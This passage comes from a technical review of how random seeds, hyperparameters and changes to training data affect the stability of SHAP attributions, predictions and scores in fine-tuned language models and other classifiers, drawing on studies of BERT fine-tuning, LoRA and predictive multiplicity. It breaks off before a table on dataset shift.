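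In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with similar error on held-out data. They compare it to a system of equations that has many solutions because it has more unknowns than independent equations. Details that don't affect held-out accuracy, such as the random seed, the method for setting initial weights or the schedule of step sizes, can then determine which of these models training produces. In their experiments on images, medical data and language, models that differed only in such details performed differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. The experiments measured performance, not attribution values, but a text with one of two redundant words hidden is a similar kind of stress test.

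In the review example, the seed could determine which word the model relies on by setting the output layer's starting weights or the order of the reviews. The learning rate and number of epochs affect how far the model moves from its pretrained associations, and a penalty on large weights can favour using both words. A single positive training review with the phrase "worth the money" would make "waste" the more reliable cue. D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification for a fixed model specification and training set, so changing the hyperparameters or the data can change which solutions are available as well as which one training reaches.

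Models can rely on misleading cues for reasons other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the labels, so well-trained models should tend to use it whatever their seed. Averaging SHAP values over many runs would preserve the credit given to the ink, because averaging removes only what differs between runs.

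Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, isolated the effect of the training sample. They kept the seed fixed and trained 50 sets of boosted decision trees, each on a different random 80% of a breast cancer dataset. Of the 435 pairs of features, 45 had a flip rate above 10%, where the flip rate is how often models disagreed about which feature mattered more. When they kept the data fixed and varied the seed, which chose the rows each tree saw, 67 pairs had a flip rate above 10%.

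Linear regression theory explains why the estimated coefficients of correlated features are so sensitive to the sample. If two standardised features have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated difference between their coefficients is at least 2σ²/(*n*(1 − ρ)), where σ² is the noise variance and *n* is the number of examples. At a correlation of 0.98, this minimum is 50 times what it is for uncorrelated features, so separating the two features' effects equally well would take 50 times as much data.

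### A theorem about rankings

Caraker and colleagues also proved that no ranking of features can have all of these properties when some models order a pair of features one way and others order it the opposite way:

- Faithful: the ranking puts the feature with the larger attribution value first, for whichever model it describes.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

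The proof uses only models A and B. A complete ranking must put one of the two words first. If it puts word 1 first, stability requires the same order for model B, where word 2 has the larger value, so the ranking is not faithful to model B. If it puts word 2 first, the ranking is not faithful to model A for the same reason. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

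The proof assumes that there are models that rank two features in opposite orders, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. It does not use correlation. How widely the theorem applies in practice depends on when the Rashomon property holds. Caraker and colleagues derive the property from symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and the model class includes the swapped version of every model, then any model that ranks one feature above the other has an equally accurate counterpart with the opposite ranking. A training procedure that treats the features alike will produce each order half the time.

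Fine-tuning a language model does not fit these conditions well. "Waste" and "money" have different meanings and appear in different contexts, and the pretrained model already represents them differently. One could build the swapped model by exchanging the two words' internal representations, but a short fine-tuning run from the usual weights is unlikely to produce it. Caraker and colleagues list a built-in preference for certain features as one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, and pretraining can supply such a preference. Fine-tuned models can still rank the two words in opposite orders, but the symmetry argument does not guarantee this or make the two orders equally likely.

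The ranking of two features is unstable only if they are similarly important as well as correlated. In Caraker and colleagues' data from the lender Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but all the models ranked them in the same order because age contributed about three times as much. In the breast cancer data, two measurements of the size of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons.

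A formula that accompanies the theorem predicts that, in boosted trees, the favoured feature's attribution will be 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. The formula assumes that attributions are proportional to how often the trees use each feature, which was only roughly true in practice. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that the trees will use the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as the other, but in the trained models the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. A language model does not split on words as a tree splits on features, so there is no reason to expect the formula to apply to language models.

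Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional SHAP does not avoid the problem when two features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. In the four-feature example, conditional removal gave both models the same values because the first two features were identical and their conditional values always tied. When the correlation is below 1, models that favour different features also give different outputs on real data, and their conditional values can again rank the two features in opposite orders.

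Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because it used a SHAP setting that fills in values from background data, which is closer to marginal removal. Its results are also inconsistent. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.5, the flip rate is 40% in one table and zero in another.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes one response, which is to rank two features only when all good models agree on their order. For models A and B, that would leave the two words unranked. The paper also warns that neural networks may have too many good models to estimate the full set realistically. A few fine-tuning runs can reveal disagreement, but they can't prove that all good models would agree.

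### From worst cases to typical changes

None of these results gives the typical change in SHAP values between fine-tuning runs. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative because the bounds use the largest gap anywhere and the full range of possible outputs. The actual change also depends on how the gaps vary across masked texts.

When two models' outputs differ by about 0.05 on masked versions of a 20-word text, the effect on a word's SHAP value depends on the pattern of these gaps. If the second model's output is 0.05 higher whenever the word is visible and 0.05 lower whenever it is hidden, the word's SHAP value rises by 0.10, the most the bound allows. If the gaps instead vary independently across masked texts, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, they mostly cancel, and the change in the word's SHAP value has a standard deviation of only about 0.005. Redundant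 cues produce the first pattern, because when a model relies more on "waste", removing that word changes its output in most contexts. The theory does not determine how much of the difference between real runs follows this pattern.

A formula from Caraker and colleagues describes the typical case more directly, but it needs measurements from repeated training. Let Δ be the mean, and σ the standard deviation, of the difference between two features' attribution values over many runs. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, a single run reverses the average order with probability Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When Δ equals σ, this probability is 16%. For boosted trees, the formula was accurate when Δ was at least half of σ. Below that, it overestimated reversals, predicting them in 40% of cases on average when 18% were observed.

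There is some evidence that fine-tuning reaches only a small part of the range of possible models. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with five seeds on 2,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. They ranked tokens by attention, a measure of how much the model draws on each token when it processes the others. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs, compared with 88% when they added random noise to the pretrained model's attention weights. The noise was larger than the changes from fine-tuning, which partly explains the difference. Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary, and they measured attention rather than SHAP values.

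Equally accurate models trained from scratch can get very different SHAP values. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 20 classifiers of news articles that differed only in their starting weights. Their average accuracy was 91%, and their predicted probabilities were nearly indistinguishable. The study compared attribution values from five methods, including Kernel SHAP, on this dataset and three tables of numerical data. The values usually differed widely between models, although the study compared each pair only on inputs that both models labeled the same. For the news articles, some of the variation in Kernel SHAP was noise from the explainer, since repeated explanations of a single model still differed noticeably at the study's setting of 300 samples. These classifiers also learned their word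 representations from scratch, whereas fine-tuned models share a pretrained starting point that may keep their SHAP values closer together.

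## Experiments on hyperparameters and the results of fine-tuning

Early BERT fine-tuning runs started from the same pretrained weights but reached very different accuracies. Researchers traced much of this variation to hyperparameters and a detail of the optimiser. They measured accuracy and predictions, not SHAP values, but a model's SHAP values depend on its predictions. By a property called local accuracy, the SHAP values for a text add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the fully masked text. If two models give different outputs for the full text, their SHAP values can therefore match only if their outputs for the fully masked text differ by the same amount.

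### Early BERT runs that failed

Dodge and colleagues' 625 runs on RTE were among 2,100 runs on four tasks, all with the same hyperparameters. The standard deviation of the scores was 6.1 points on MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 10.1 points on CoLA, where it decides whether a sentence is grammatical. The scores on MRPC and RTE fell into two clusters, one of them made up of failed runs that did little better than guessing.

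Dodge and colleagues also tested whether some seeds are better than others by comparing the best set of starting weights with the worst, and the best data order with the worst, on each task. All eight comparisons gave p-values below 0.05. These p-values overstate the evidence, because picking the best and worst of 25 seeds after seeing the results would typically give about 0.01 even if all seeds were equally good. Only three of the eight are far below that. However, one set of starting weights ranked in the top three on all four tasks, which would rarely happen by chance. Zhou and colleagues, who used only five seeds but 13 tasks, found no seed that was consistently best.

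### A missing step in the optimiser

Zhang and colleagues traced most of the failed runs to the optimiser. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (how the error changes with that weight) and one of the squared gradient. Each update is the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Standard Adam corrects for this, but the version released with BERT lacked the correction, and several popular software libraries copied that version.

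With Adam's usual settings, leaving out the correction multiplies update number *t* by

$$\frac{1-0.9^t}{\sqrt{1-0.999^t}}$$

This factor is 3.2 at the first update, peaks at about 6.6 at the twelfth, and falls to 2.2 by update 235, roughly the end of three epochs on RTE with a batch size of 32. By update 3,000 it is 1.03. On a dataset as small as RTE, every update is therefore at least twice as large as the chosen learning rate implies, while on a large dataset most of the training is almost unaffected. Two researchers who report the same learning rate but use different libraries may have trained with different effective learning rates.

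Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with 50 seeds on each of four small tasks, with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs had an accuracy below 55%, which is close to guessing. The correction greatly reduced the spread of results on all four tasks. On the full MNLI dataset, which is much larger, it made no difference to performance.

### Longer training and new top layers

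Zhang and colleagues then tested two other changes, using the corrected optimiser and 20 seeds. One was to train for more than the usual three epochs. The other was to replace the pretrained weights in the top few of BERT's 24 layers with random ones, on the theory that these layers are too specialised for pretraining. The table gives the mean test score and standard deviation for four of their datasets, two of which they had cut to 1,000 training examples.

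| Dataset | 3 epochs | 3 epochs, new top layers | Longer | Longer, new top layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 ± 2.5 | 72.6 ± 1.6 | 72.3 ± 1.9 | 73.1 ± 1.3 |
| CoLA | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 63.9 ± 1.9 | 62.4 ± 1.7 | 61.9 ± 2.3 |
| MRPC, 1,000 examples | 80.5 ± 3.3 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 83.8 ± 2.1 | 86.0 ± 1.2 |
| MNLI, 1,000 examples | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |

The biggest gains came on the small version of MNLI, where three epochs amount to only 96 updates. On CoLA, neither change reduced the spread. Reinitialising the top layers means many more weights start at random, yet the results usually varied less, so the number of random starting weights is a poor guide to how much the seed will matter. Zhang and colleagues also tried weight decay, which did not noticeably affect stability once they had corrected the optimiser.

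Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) found in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* that small datasets, which many researchers had blamed for the instability, made training unstable mainly by reducing the number of updates. They drew 1,000 training examples from each of three larger datasets and fine-tuned BERT-large with 25 seeds. With three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full data. When they trained for as many updates as on the full data, the spread in scores was almost as small as with the full data, and only one run failed, on CoLA. Average scores stayed lower because the model had fewer examples to learn from.

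### Failure to train and differences in generalisation

Mosbach and colleagues showed that the spread in scores has two separate causes. In a failed run, the training error stays close to that of random guessing. The gradients in the lower layers are close to zero, so training changes only the top layers. In one successful run on RTE, the gradients were also small for about the first 70 updates but then grew, and by the end were nearly 100 times as large as in a failed run.

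The other cause appears among runs that train successfully. Mosbach and colleagues trained ten such runs on RTE for 20 epochs, and all of them fitted the training data almost perfectly but differed in accuracy on new examples. Researchers can easily spot and discard failed runs because their training error stays high, but they can't use training error to tell the successful runs apart.

To fix this, they used the corrected optimiser and trained for 20 epochs instead of three, keeping the learning rate at 0.00002. The table shows the results over 25 seeds. The scores are accuracy for RTE, F1 (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) for MRPC, and a correlation multiplied by 100 for CoLA.

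| Task | Original recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 |
| MRPC | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 90.3 ± 0.8 |
| CoLA | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

The original recipe's standard deviation of 4.5 on RTE makes it look more stable than it was. Its mean accuracy of 50.9% is below the 53% a model would get by always guessing the more common label, so most runs must have failed, and failed runs all score about the same. If a share *p* of runs fails and failed runs score *g* points lower on average, the failures add *p*(1 − *p*)*g*² to the variance. This term is largest when half the runs fail and zero when all of them fail.

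### The seed matters more at high learning rates

Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, used the corrected optimiser and trained for five epochs. At a learning rate of 0.00002, BERT-large had an average accuracy of 71.3% on RTE, with a standard deviation of only 1.8 points. They then raised the rate to 0.00005 for BERT and 0.00003 for RoBERTa to produce failures, and 9 to 13 of the 20 runs failed for each combination of model and task. The correction therefore doesn't prevent failure at every learning rate, and a seed effect measured with one set of hyperparameters applies only to that set.

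The same interaction occurs outside fine-tuning. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained small image classifiers 1,000 times at each of several learning rates. Doubling the rate from its best value raised the variance in the models' underlying accuracy about fivefold. *Straight to Zero* (2025), a study of language model pretraining, found very little variation between seeds except at the highest learning rate with no decay, where the training error sometimes spiked and did not fully recover.

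How much the seed matters thus depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the optimiser. Maeda and Lu's setup was probably fairly stable, with a low learning rate and about 8,400 updates. Their two runs were equally accurate, so a failure to train cannot explain why the SHAP values disagreed.

### Equal accuracy with different predictions

Two models can be equally accurate but make errors on different examples. An example is the set of runs on yes-or-no questions by Zhou and colleagues (listed in the conference proceedings under Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025). Out of 1,000 questions, each of two runs gets about 150 wrong. They share about 124 of these errors and each makes 26 of its own, so they disagree on 52 questions despite being equally accurate.

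However, the study's figure for how often two runs were both correct on MRPC cannot be right. The study reports 52.3%, but it also reports an average accuracy of 90.3%. If each run is correct on 90.3% of the examples, both must be correct on at least 80.6%.

Du and Nguyen fine-tuned BERT-large with ten seeds and found that pairs of models disagreed on 13.8% of the RTE examples and 9.1% of the MRPC examples. They also tested methods for stabilising training, and the method with the smallest spread in scores did not give the most consistent predictions. On MRPC, Mixout, which randomly swaps weights back to their pretrained values during training, gave the smallest standard deviation in F1, 0.7 points. But its runs still disagreed on 8.8% of examples, close to the 9.1% with ordinary training. Reinitialising the top layers gave a standard deviation of 0.8 points and cut the disagreement to 7.1%.

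Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) defines the issue as whether an equally valid model could have made a different prediction, regardless of whether the original prediction is correct. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to language models fine-tuned on tables of data written out as text. It counts models as competitors if their error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's, and it measures the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. Adding models to the set cannot lower that share, so figures from different studies are comparable only if the sets are the same size. The experiments changed only the random seed.

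In *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity*, Cavus, Woźnica and Biecek (2025) trained six types of model on 21 tabular datasets, using different hyperparameters. None were language models. For each type, they recorded the largest share of predictions that changed when they moved away from the default settings. This share averaged 4% for nearest-neighbour models, about 20% for random forests and 62% for boosted trees.

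We can learn little about equally accurate models from the 62%. On a task with two classes, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their error rates must sum to at least their rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 62% of cases, at least one of them is wrong on 31% or more. Taking the maximum over many settings probably picked out some very poor ones. The plots that Cavus and colleagues made for selected datasets are more relevant, because they show that settings with the same F1 differed from the default model's predictions by quite different amounts. Even there, part of the difference may come from the seed, which also affects random forests and boosted trees.

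### How much of the spread comes from the test set

A model's test accuracy is an estimate of its accuracy on all possible examples. Jordan argues that much of the variation between runs is noise in this estimate. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed, and split the test images into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.15 points, but he estimated that the standard deviation of accuracy on all possible examples was only 0.033 points.

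His explanation is that the runs make nearly independent errors. Whether a run gets one image wrong says almost nothing about whether it will get another wrong, beyond how hard each image is. This leads to a simple check for tasks with two classes. Suppose a share ε of runs gets a particular example wrong. Two runs then disagree on it with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and it adds ε(1 − ε)/*n*² to the variance of accuracy on a test set of *n* examples. If errors are independent and two runs disagree on an average share *D* of the examples, the standard deviation of accuracy should be

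$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{2n}}$$

On QNLI, a question-answering task with 5,464 test examples, Zhou and colleagues' runs disagreed on 3.2%. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.17 points, and they observed 0.16. Du and Nguyen's RTE test set had only about 139 examples, so a disagreement of 13.8% implies 2.2 points, compared with the 1.8 they observed. In both cases the runs could be equally good overall, with the whole spread in accuracy coming from the small size of the test set. On RTE they would still disagree on one example in seven. (Ten runs are too few to rule out real differences of a point or two.)

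Jordan found an exception in BERT-large. He fine-tuned it and the smaller BERT-base 1,000 times each on MRPC. Accuracy across the BERT-base runs had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.21 points. For BERT-large the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some of its runs really were better than others. Jordan attributes this variation to unstable training, and a more stable recipe might reduce it.

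In image classifiers trained from scratch, two runs typically disagree about as often as each is wrong. The fine-tuned language models disagree less often than they are wrong. Du and Nguyen's runs were wrong on 28.7% of the RTE examples but disagreed on 13.8%, and Zhou and colleagues' runs were wrong on 15% of the yes-or-no questions but disagreed on 5.2%. The shared pretrained weights may be one reason, because they could lead every run to make some of the same mistakes.

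Underlying accuracy also varies more on unfamiliar inputs. Jordan trained 1,000 larger image classifiers and estimated a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. He could not explain the increase. Accuracy may also vary more on masked texts, which are unlike the training data too.

### Low-rank adapters and larger models

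Updating every weight in a model with billions of weights takes a lot of computing resources, so many researchers now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two much smaller trainable matrices, *B* and *A*. The rank is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank of 16 means training 32,000 numbers instead of a million. *B* starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. *A* starts with random values, so the seed still affects how the model learns.

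Training fewer weights might reduce the effect of the seed, and an early study of a related method supported this. In *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, Han, Pang and Wu (2021) inserted small trainable layers into a frozen BERT-base and fine-tuned it on RTE with ten seeds. Accuracy varied much less than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the gradients did not vanish.

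LoRA can still fail when the learning rate is too high. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-1B, a model with about a billion weights, to solve mathematics problems, with three runs at each of 12 learning rates. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the higher rates with a batch size of 128. It covers LoRA and DoRA, a variant that learns the size and direction of the weight changes separately.

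| Learning rate | LoRA | DoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00036 | 18.6 ± 0.4 | 18.3 ± 0.2 |
| 0.00063 | 19.6 ± 0.1 | 19.7 ± 0.7 |
| 0.0011 | 20.3 ± 0.3 | 20.3 ± 0.6 |
| 0.0020 | 17.0 ± 2.7 | 12.9 ± 10.0 |
| 0.0036 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |

The pattern resembles the one in BERT. The seed hardly matters at the best learning rate, every run fails at the highest rate shown, and in between, whether a run fails depends on the seed. DoRA would have a standard deviation of 10.0 if two of its runs solved nearly 19% of the problems and the third about 1%. The best rate is only one step below the rate where the seed starts to matter this much, so a researcher who tunes for accuracy alone may choose a rate close to that point.

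Other experiments confirm that accuracy under LoRA depends heavily on the hyperparameters. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy was 66.2% at a learning rate of 0.00005, 77.6% near 0.0002 and 61.1% at 0.0005. *PLoRA* (2025) started from the best combination of settings and changed one at a time, using Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion weights. Changing the learning rate shifted accuracy by up to 14.2 points, changing the rank by up to 13.1 and changing the batch size by up to 11.3. These maximum differences include poor settings that a careful researcher would reject.

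The evidence on batch size is mixed. In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that batch size could change LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems by more than 10 points, even when they tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. Lee and colleagues found that batch sizes of 16, 64 and 128 gave almost the same best score, although very large batches did worse. The number of updates may explain much of the effect of batch size. One epoch on 100,000 examples gives 6,250 updates at a batch size of 16 but fewer than 200 at 512. Batch size still had some effect when Lee and Lee held the number of updates fixed. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 72.7 to 65.3 when the batch size rose to 256 and the learning rate stayed at 0.00005.

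At ordinary settings, the effect of the seed on larger models ranges from negligible to substantial. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three LoRA runs that scored 52.2%, 52.2% and 52.0% on trivia questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three LoRA runs of a model with 35 billion weights, trained to reason in Greek. This standard deviation was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study, but three runs are too few to estimate it well, and its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The share of responses without the requested answer line also varied between seeds, from 3% to 41%, but it was higher in the runs with higher accuracy, so missing answer lines do not explain the lower scores.

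Label errors in the training data can also make the success of fine-tuning depend on the seed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that Llama-2, fine-tuned on a classification task with 40% of the labels flipped, coped with the errors under some seeds and collapsed under others.

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant recent experiment on classifiers like those SHAP usually explains. They trained models with 400 million weights to label prompts as safe or unsafe, with up to 15 seeds per setup. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 points more accurate than LoRA. When they used the same search to choose each method's learning rate, the difference disappeared for the model built like BERT, so full fine-tuning's apparent advantage on that model had come from the learning rate.

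The main BERT findings therefore still hold for larger models and LoRA, except the one about the missing optimiser correction, which applies only to the older software. But these experiments mostly compare scores, and models trained with different hyperparameters can get the same score while making different predictions. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, models fine-tuned with LoRA solved 20.0% of the problems with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.0002, and 20.3% with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate more than five times as high. With these scores, the two settings could have solved almost exactly the same problems or entirely different ones.

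## Experiments on changes to the training data

Researchers can change training data in four ways: by drawing a different random sample from the same source, adding or removing a few examples, changing the mixture of examples, or using labels with more errors. Several groups have measured how these changes affect SHAP values, but only in decision trees or small neural networks trained from scratch. The experiments on pretrained language models measured scores or answers, so they can only suggest an effect on SHAP values.

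### A different random sample

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared the effects of the sample, the seed and the choice of hyperparameters on five tasks, including fine-tuning BERT on RTE and on a sentiment task. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each. To vary the sample, they used bootstrapping, which draws a training set at random with replacement. Some examples then appear several times, and the roughly 37% that are never drawn serve as the test set.

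Bootstrapping caused the largest variance in test scores. The starting weights and the order of the data each generally caused less than half as much. Bouthillier and colleagues also ran three automatic hyperparameter search methods, repeating each search 20 times. On average, the scores varied about as much between repeated searches as between sets of starting weights.

However, much of the bootstrap variance does not come from differences between the models, because each run also has a different test set. If a model is right with probability *p* on each of *n* test examples, and its errors are independent, chance alone gives its measured accuracy a standard deviation of

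$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The choice of test examples alone gives measured accuracy a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's underlying accuracy and n is the number of test examples. At 90% accuracy on 1,000 examples, this is 0.95 percentage points. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the formula roughly matched the spread they observed on their three classification tasks. Since the formula leaves out any variation between the trained models, their underlying accuracy may have varied little from one training sample to the next.

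Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, separated the choice of training examples from the choice of test set. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on seven text classification tasks, with 1,000 labelled examples per run. They varied the split into training, validation and test data, which training examples to label, the order of the data, and the starting weights.

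To measure the effect of data order, for example, they fixed the other three factors and trained ten models in different orders. They repeated this for 100 combinations of the other factors, which gives 1,000 models. The average standard deviation within the groups of ten, *c*, measures the effect of order. The standard deviation of the 100 group averages, *m*, measures the effect of everything else. If *g* is the standard deviation when all the factors vary together, the importance of order is

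$$\frac{c-m}{g}$$

A positive value means that the factor alone causes more spread than all the others combined. Averaged over the tasks, the importance was 0.52 for the data split and 0.34 for the choice of labelled examples. The second figure better reflects the effect on the model, because the data split also changes the test set. On two-class tasks, importance averaged 0.25 for data order and 0.19 for the starting weights. On tasks with more classes, the average for data order fell to −0.14, and the average for the starting weights fell to −0.30 for BERT and 0.04 for RoBERTa.

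### How the sample and the seed interact

These scores also show that the factors interact. On the sentiment task, BERT's importance scores were 0.45 for data order and 0.33 for starting weights. If the effects added up, the two scores could not both be positive, because each factor would have to cause more spread than the other. Both can be positive when the effect of one factor depends on the other, so that an order that works well with one set of starting weights works badly with another. In the extreme case, changing any factor would give the model a new random score, and every factor would have an importance of about 0.68 (1 − 1/√10, because averaging ten runs divides the spread by √10). Dodge and colleagues' runs on RTE were close to this extreme, since varying either the order or the starting weights gave nearly the full spread.

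An experiment that compares two datasets under a single seed can therefore be misleading. Pecher and colleagues illustrate this with a related method, in which a model reads a few labelled examples in its prompt and its weights do not change. For one model, changing the order of the examples gave a standard deviation of 3.0 points when the other factors were fixed in one combination, but 0.9 points on average over many combinations. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) argues that ignoring such interactions between factors is one of the main reasons studies of randomness reach inconsistent findings.

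### Resampled data and SHAP values

In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the SHAP values of boosted trees trained on bootstrap samples. They simulated 600 cases with 1,000 features, only ten of which were related to the outcome. They ranked the features by a score that is higher when SHAP values are large and vary little from run to run. With 1,000 bootstrap samples, eight of the ten related features ranked in the top 12. With ten bootstrap samples, eight still did, but the weakest related features ranked much lower than before.

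An ordinary ranking from a single split did much worse and gave no credit to the feature most strongly related to the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the bootstrap results, in which that feature received some credit in all 1,000 runs. The single run was either very unlucky or not quite comparable to the bootstrap runs, so it probably exaggerates the usual risk. Xiang and colleagues also show three splits of one gene dataset that all gave perfect test scores but different top genes.

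Changing the test set can also change SHAP rankings, because researchers usually rank features by their average SHAP values over the test cases. In another experiment with boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings for 37% of feature pairs when each run had its own split into training and test data. When they fixed both sets and varied only the seed, the figure was 23%. They attribute the difference to the changing test set, but fixing the split also removed the variation in the training data, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. To separate them, researchers would have to train models on different samples and calculate every model's SHAP values on the same test cases.

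### Removing one example

Some changes to the training data are much smaller than drawing a new sample. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* gives the example of an institution that retrains its model after receiving a few new records or deleting a person's data at their request. It lists such changes among the causes of conflicting predictions.

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and two image datasets, either changing the random seed or leaving out one training example. For each tabular dataset and type of change, they trained 500 models and compared random groups of 24. In the results below, "any disagreement" is the share of test cases on which at least two of the 24 models gave different predictions. Top-5 overlap is the average share of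 the five highest-ranked features that two models have in common.

| Dataset | Any disagreement, new seed | Any disagreement, one example removed | Top-5 overlap, new seed | Top-5 overlap, one example removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57% | 26% | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Adult income | 8.7% | 6.3% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Seizures | 6.0% | 3.1% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.1% | 0.76 | 0.91 |
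| Warfarin doses | 9.8% | 3.3% | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Removing one example had less effect than changing the seed on all five tabular datasets, but the effect was still large on some. On the German credit data, which have only 800 examples, removing one changed about half of the top five features. On one image dataset of tissue samples, removing an example had about as much effect as changing the seed.

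Leaving out an example can also change the order of the remaining examples, so the removed example may not be responsible for the whole effect. Fine-tuned language models, which start from shared pretrained weights, might respond differently from these networks.

The attribution values in the table are gradients, not SHAP values. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. Black and colleagues proved that two models can assign the same class to every input but have completely different gradients almost everywhere. The proof takes an unrelated function and shifts it up or down in each region until it gives the right class, which leaves its slopes unchanged except near the boundaries. The proof does not carry over directly to SHAP values because these shifts affect how much the output changes when a feature is hidden, which SHAP values depend on.

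Black and colleagues also tested a remedy, in which several models vote on each case and give no answer unless the majority is statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, five models can never give an answer, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. With ten models, at least nine must agree. No two groups of ten or more models gave conflicting answers on any test case. On the German credit data, however, groups of ten models trained with different seeds gave no answer in 29% of cases. Averaging the models' gradients also made the attributions more consistent, and agreement rose with the number of models.

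### Retraining after the data shift

Data often change because conditions change or new records arrive. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied how much explanations change when a model is updated on shifted data. In their example, a rejected loan applicant learns that a low salary led to the rejection and works to raise it. The lender then retrains its model, and credit score matters more in the new version.

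They first derived a limit on how far the weights can move. Let θ₁ be the weights of the old model and θ₂ the weights after training on the new data. The distance *d* between the datasets pairs each old example with a new one so that the total difference between their features is as small as possible. Then

$$\lVert \theta_2 - \theta_1 \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}} + C$$

*L* limits how quickly the old model's output can change as its input changes, γ is the strength of weight decay, and *C* is a constant that the theory treats as small. If the examples move by a total of *d*, the old model's error on them rises by at most about *L* times *d*. Weight decay adds a penalty that grows with the square of the weights, so the error rises steeply on either side of its minimum. If the old weights' error is only slightly above the new minimum, they must therefore be close to the weights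 at that minimum. Quadrupling γ halves the main term of the limit.

The average change in the gradients, which serve as the explanations, is at most the change in the weights multiplied by how sensitive the gradients are to the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, Meyer and colleagues showed that this sensitivity is lower when the weights are small and when the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input, bends gently. Weight decay therefore helps limit the change in the gradients both by reducing how far the weights move and by keeping them small.

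These limits rest on strong assumptions, including that training always reaches a single best set of weights. The distance *d* also does not account for labels. If someone corrects half the labels without changing the features, *d* is zero, although the new model could be very different.

Meyer and colleagues tested their predictions on three datasets, using networks with five layers of 50 units. They either added random noise to the features or, for a dataset of life expectancy by country, trained first on the data from before 2012 and then on all the years. They also compared two ways of updating the model: continuing training from the old weights, and retraining from the old model's initial random weights. The table shows the average changes for the life expectancy data. ReLU is a common activation function with a sharp corner, and softplus is a rounded version of it that bends more gently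 at the lower setting.

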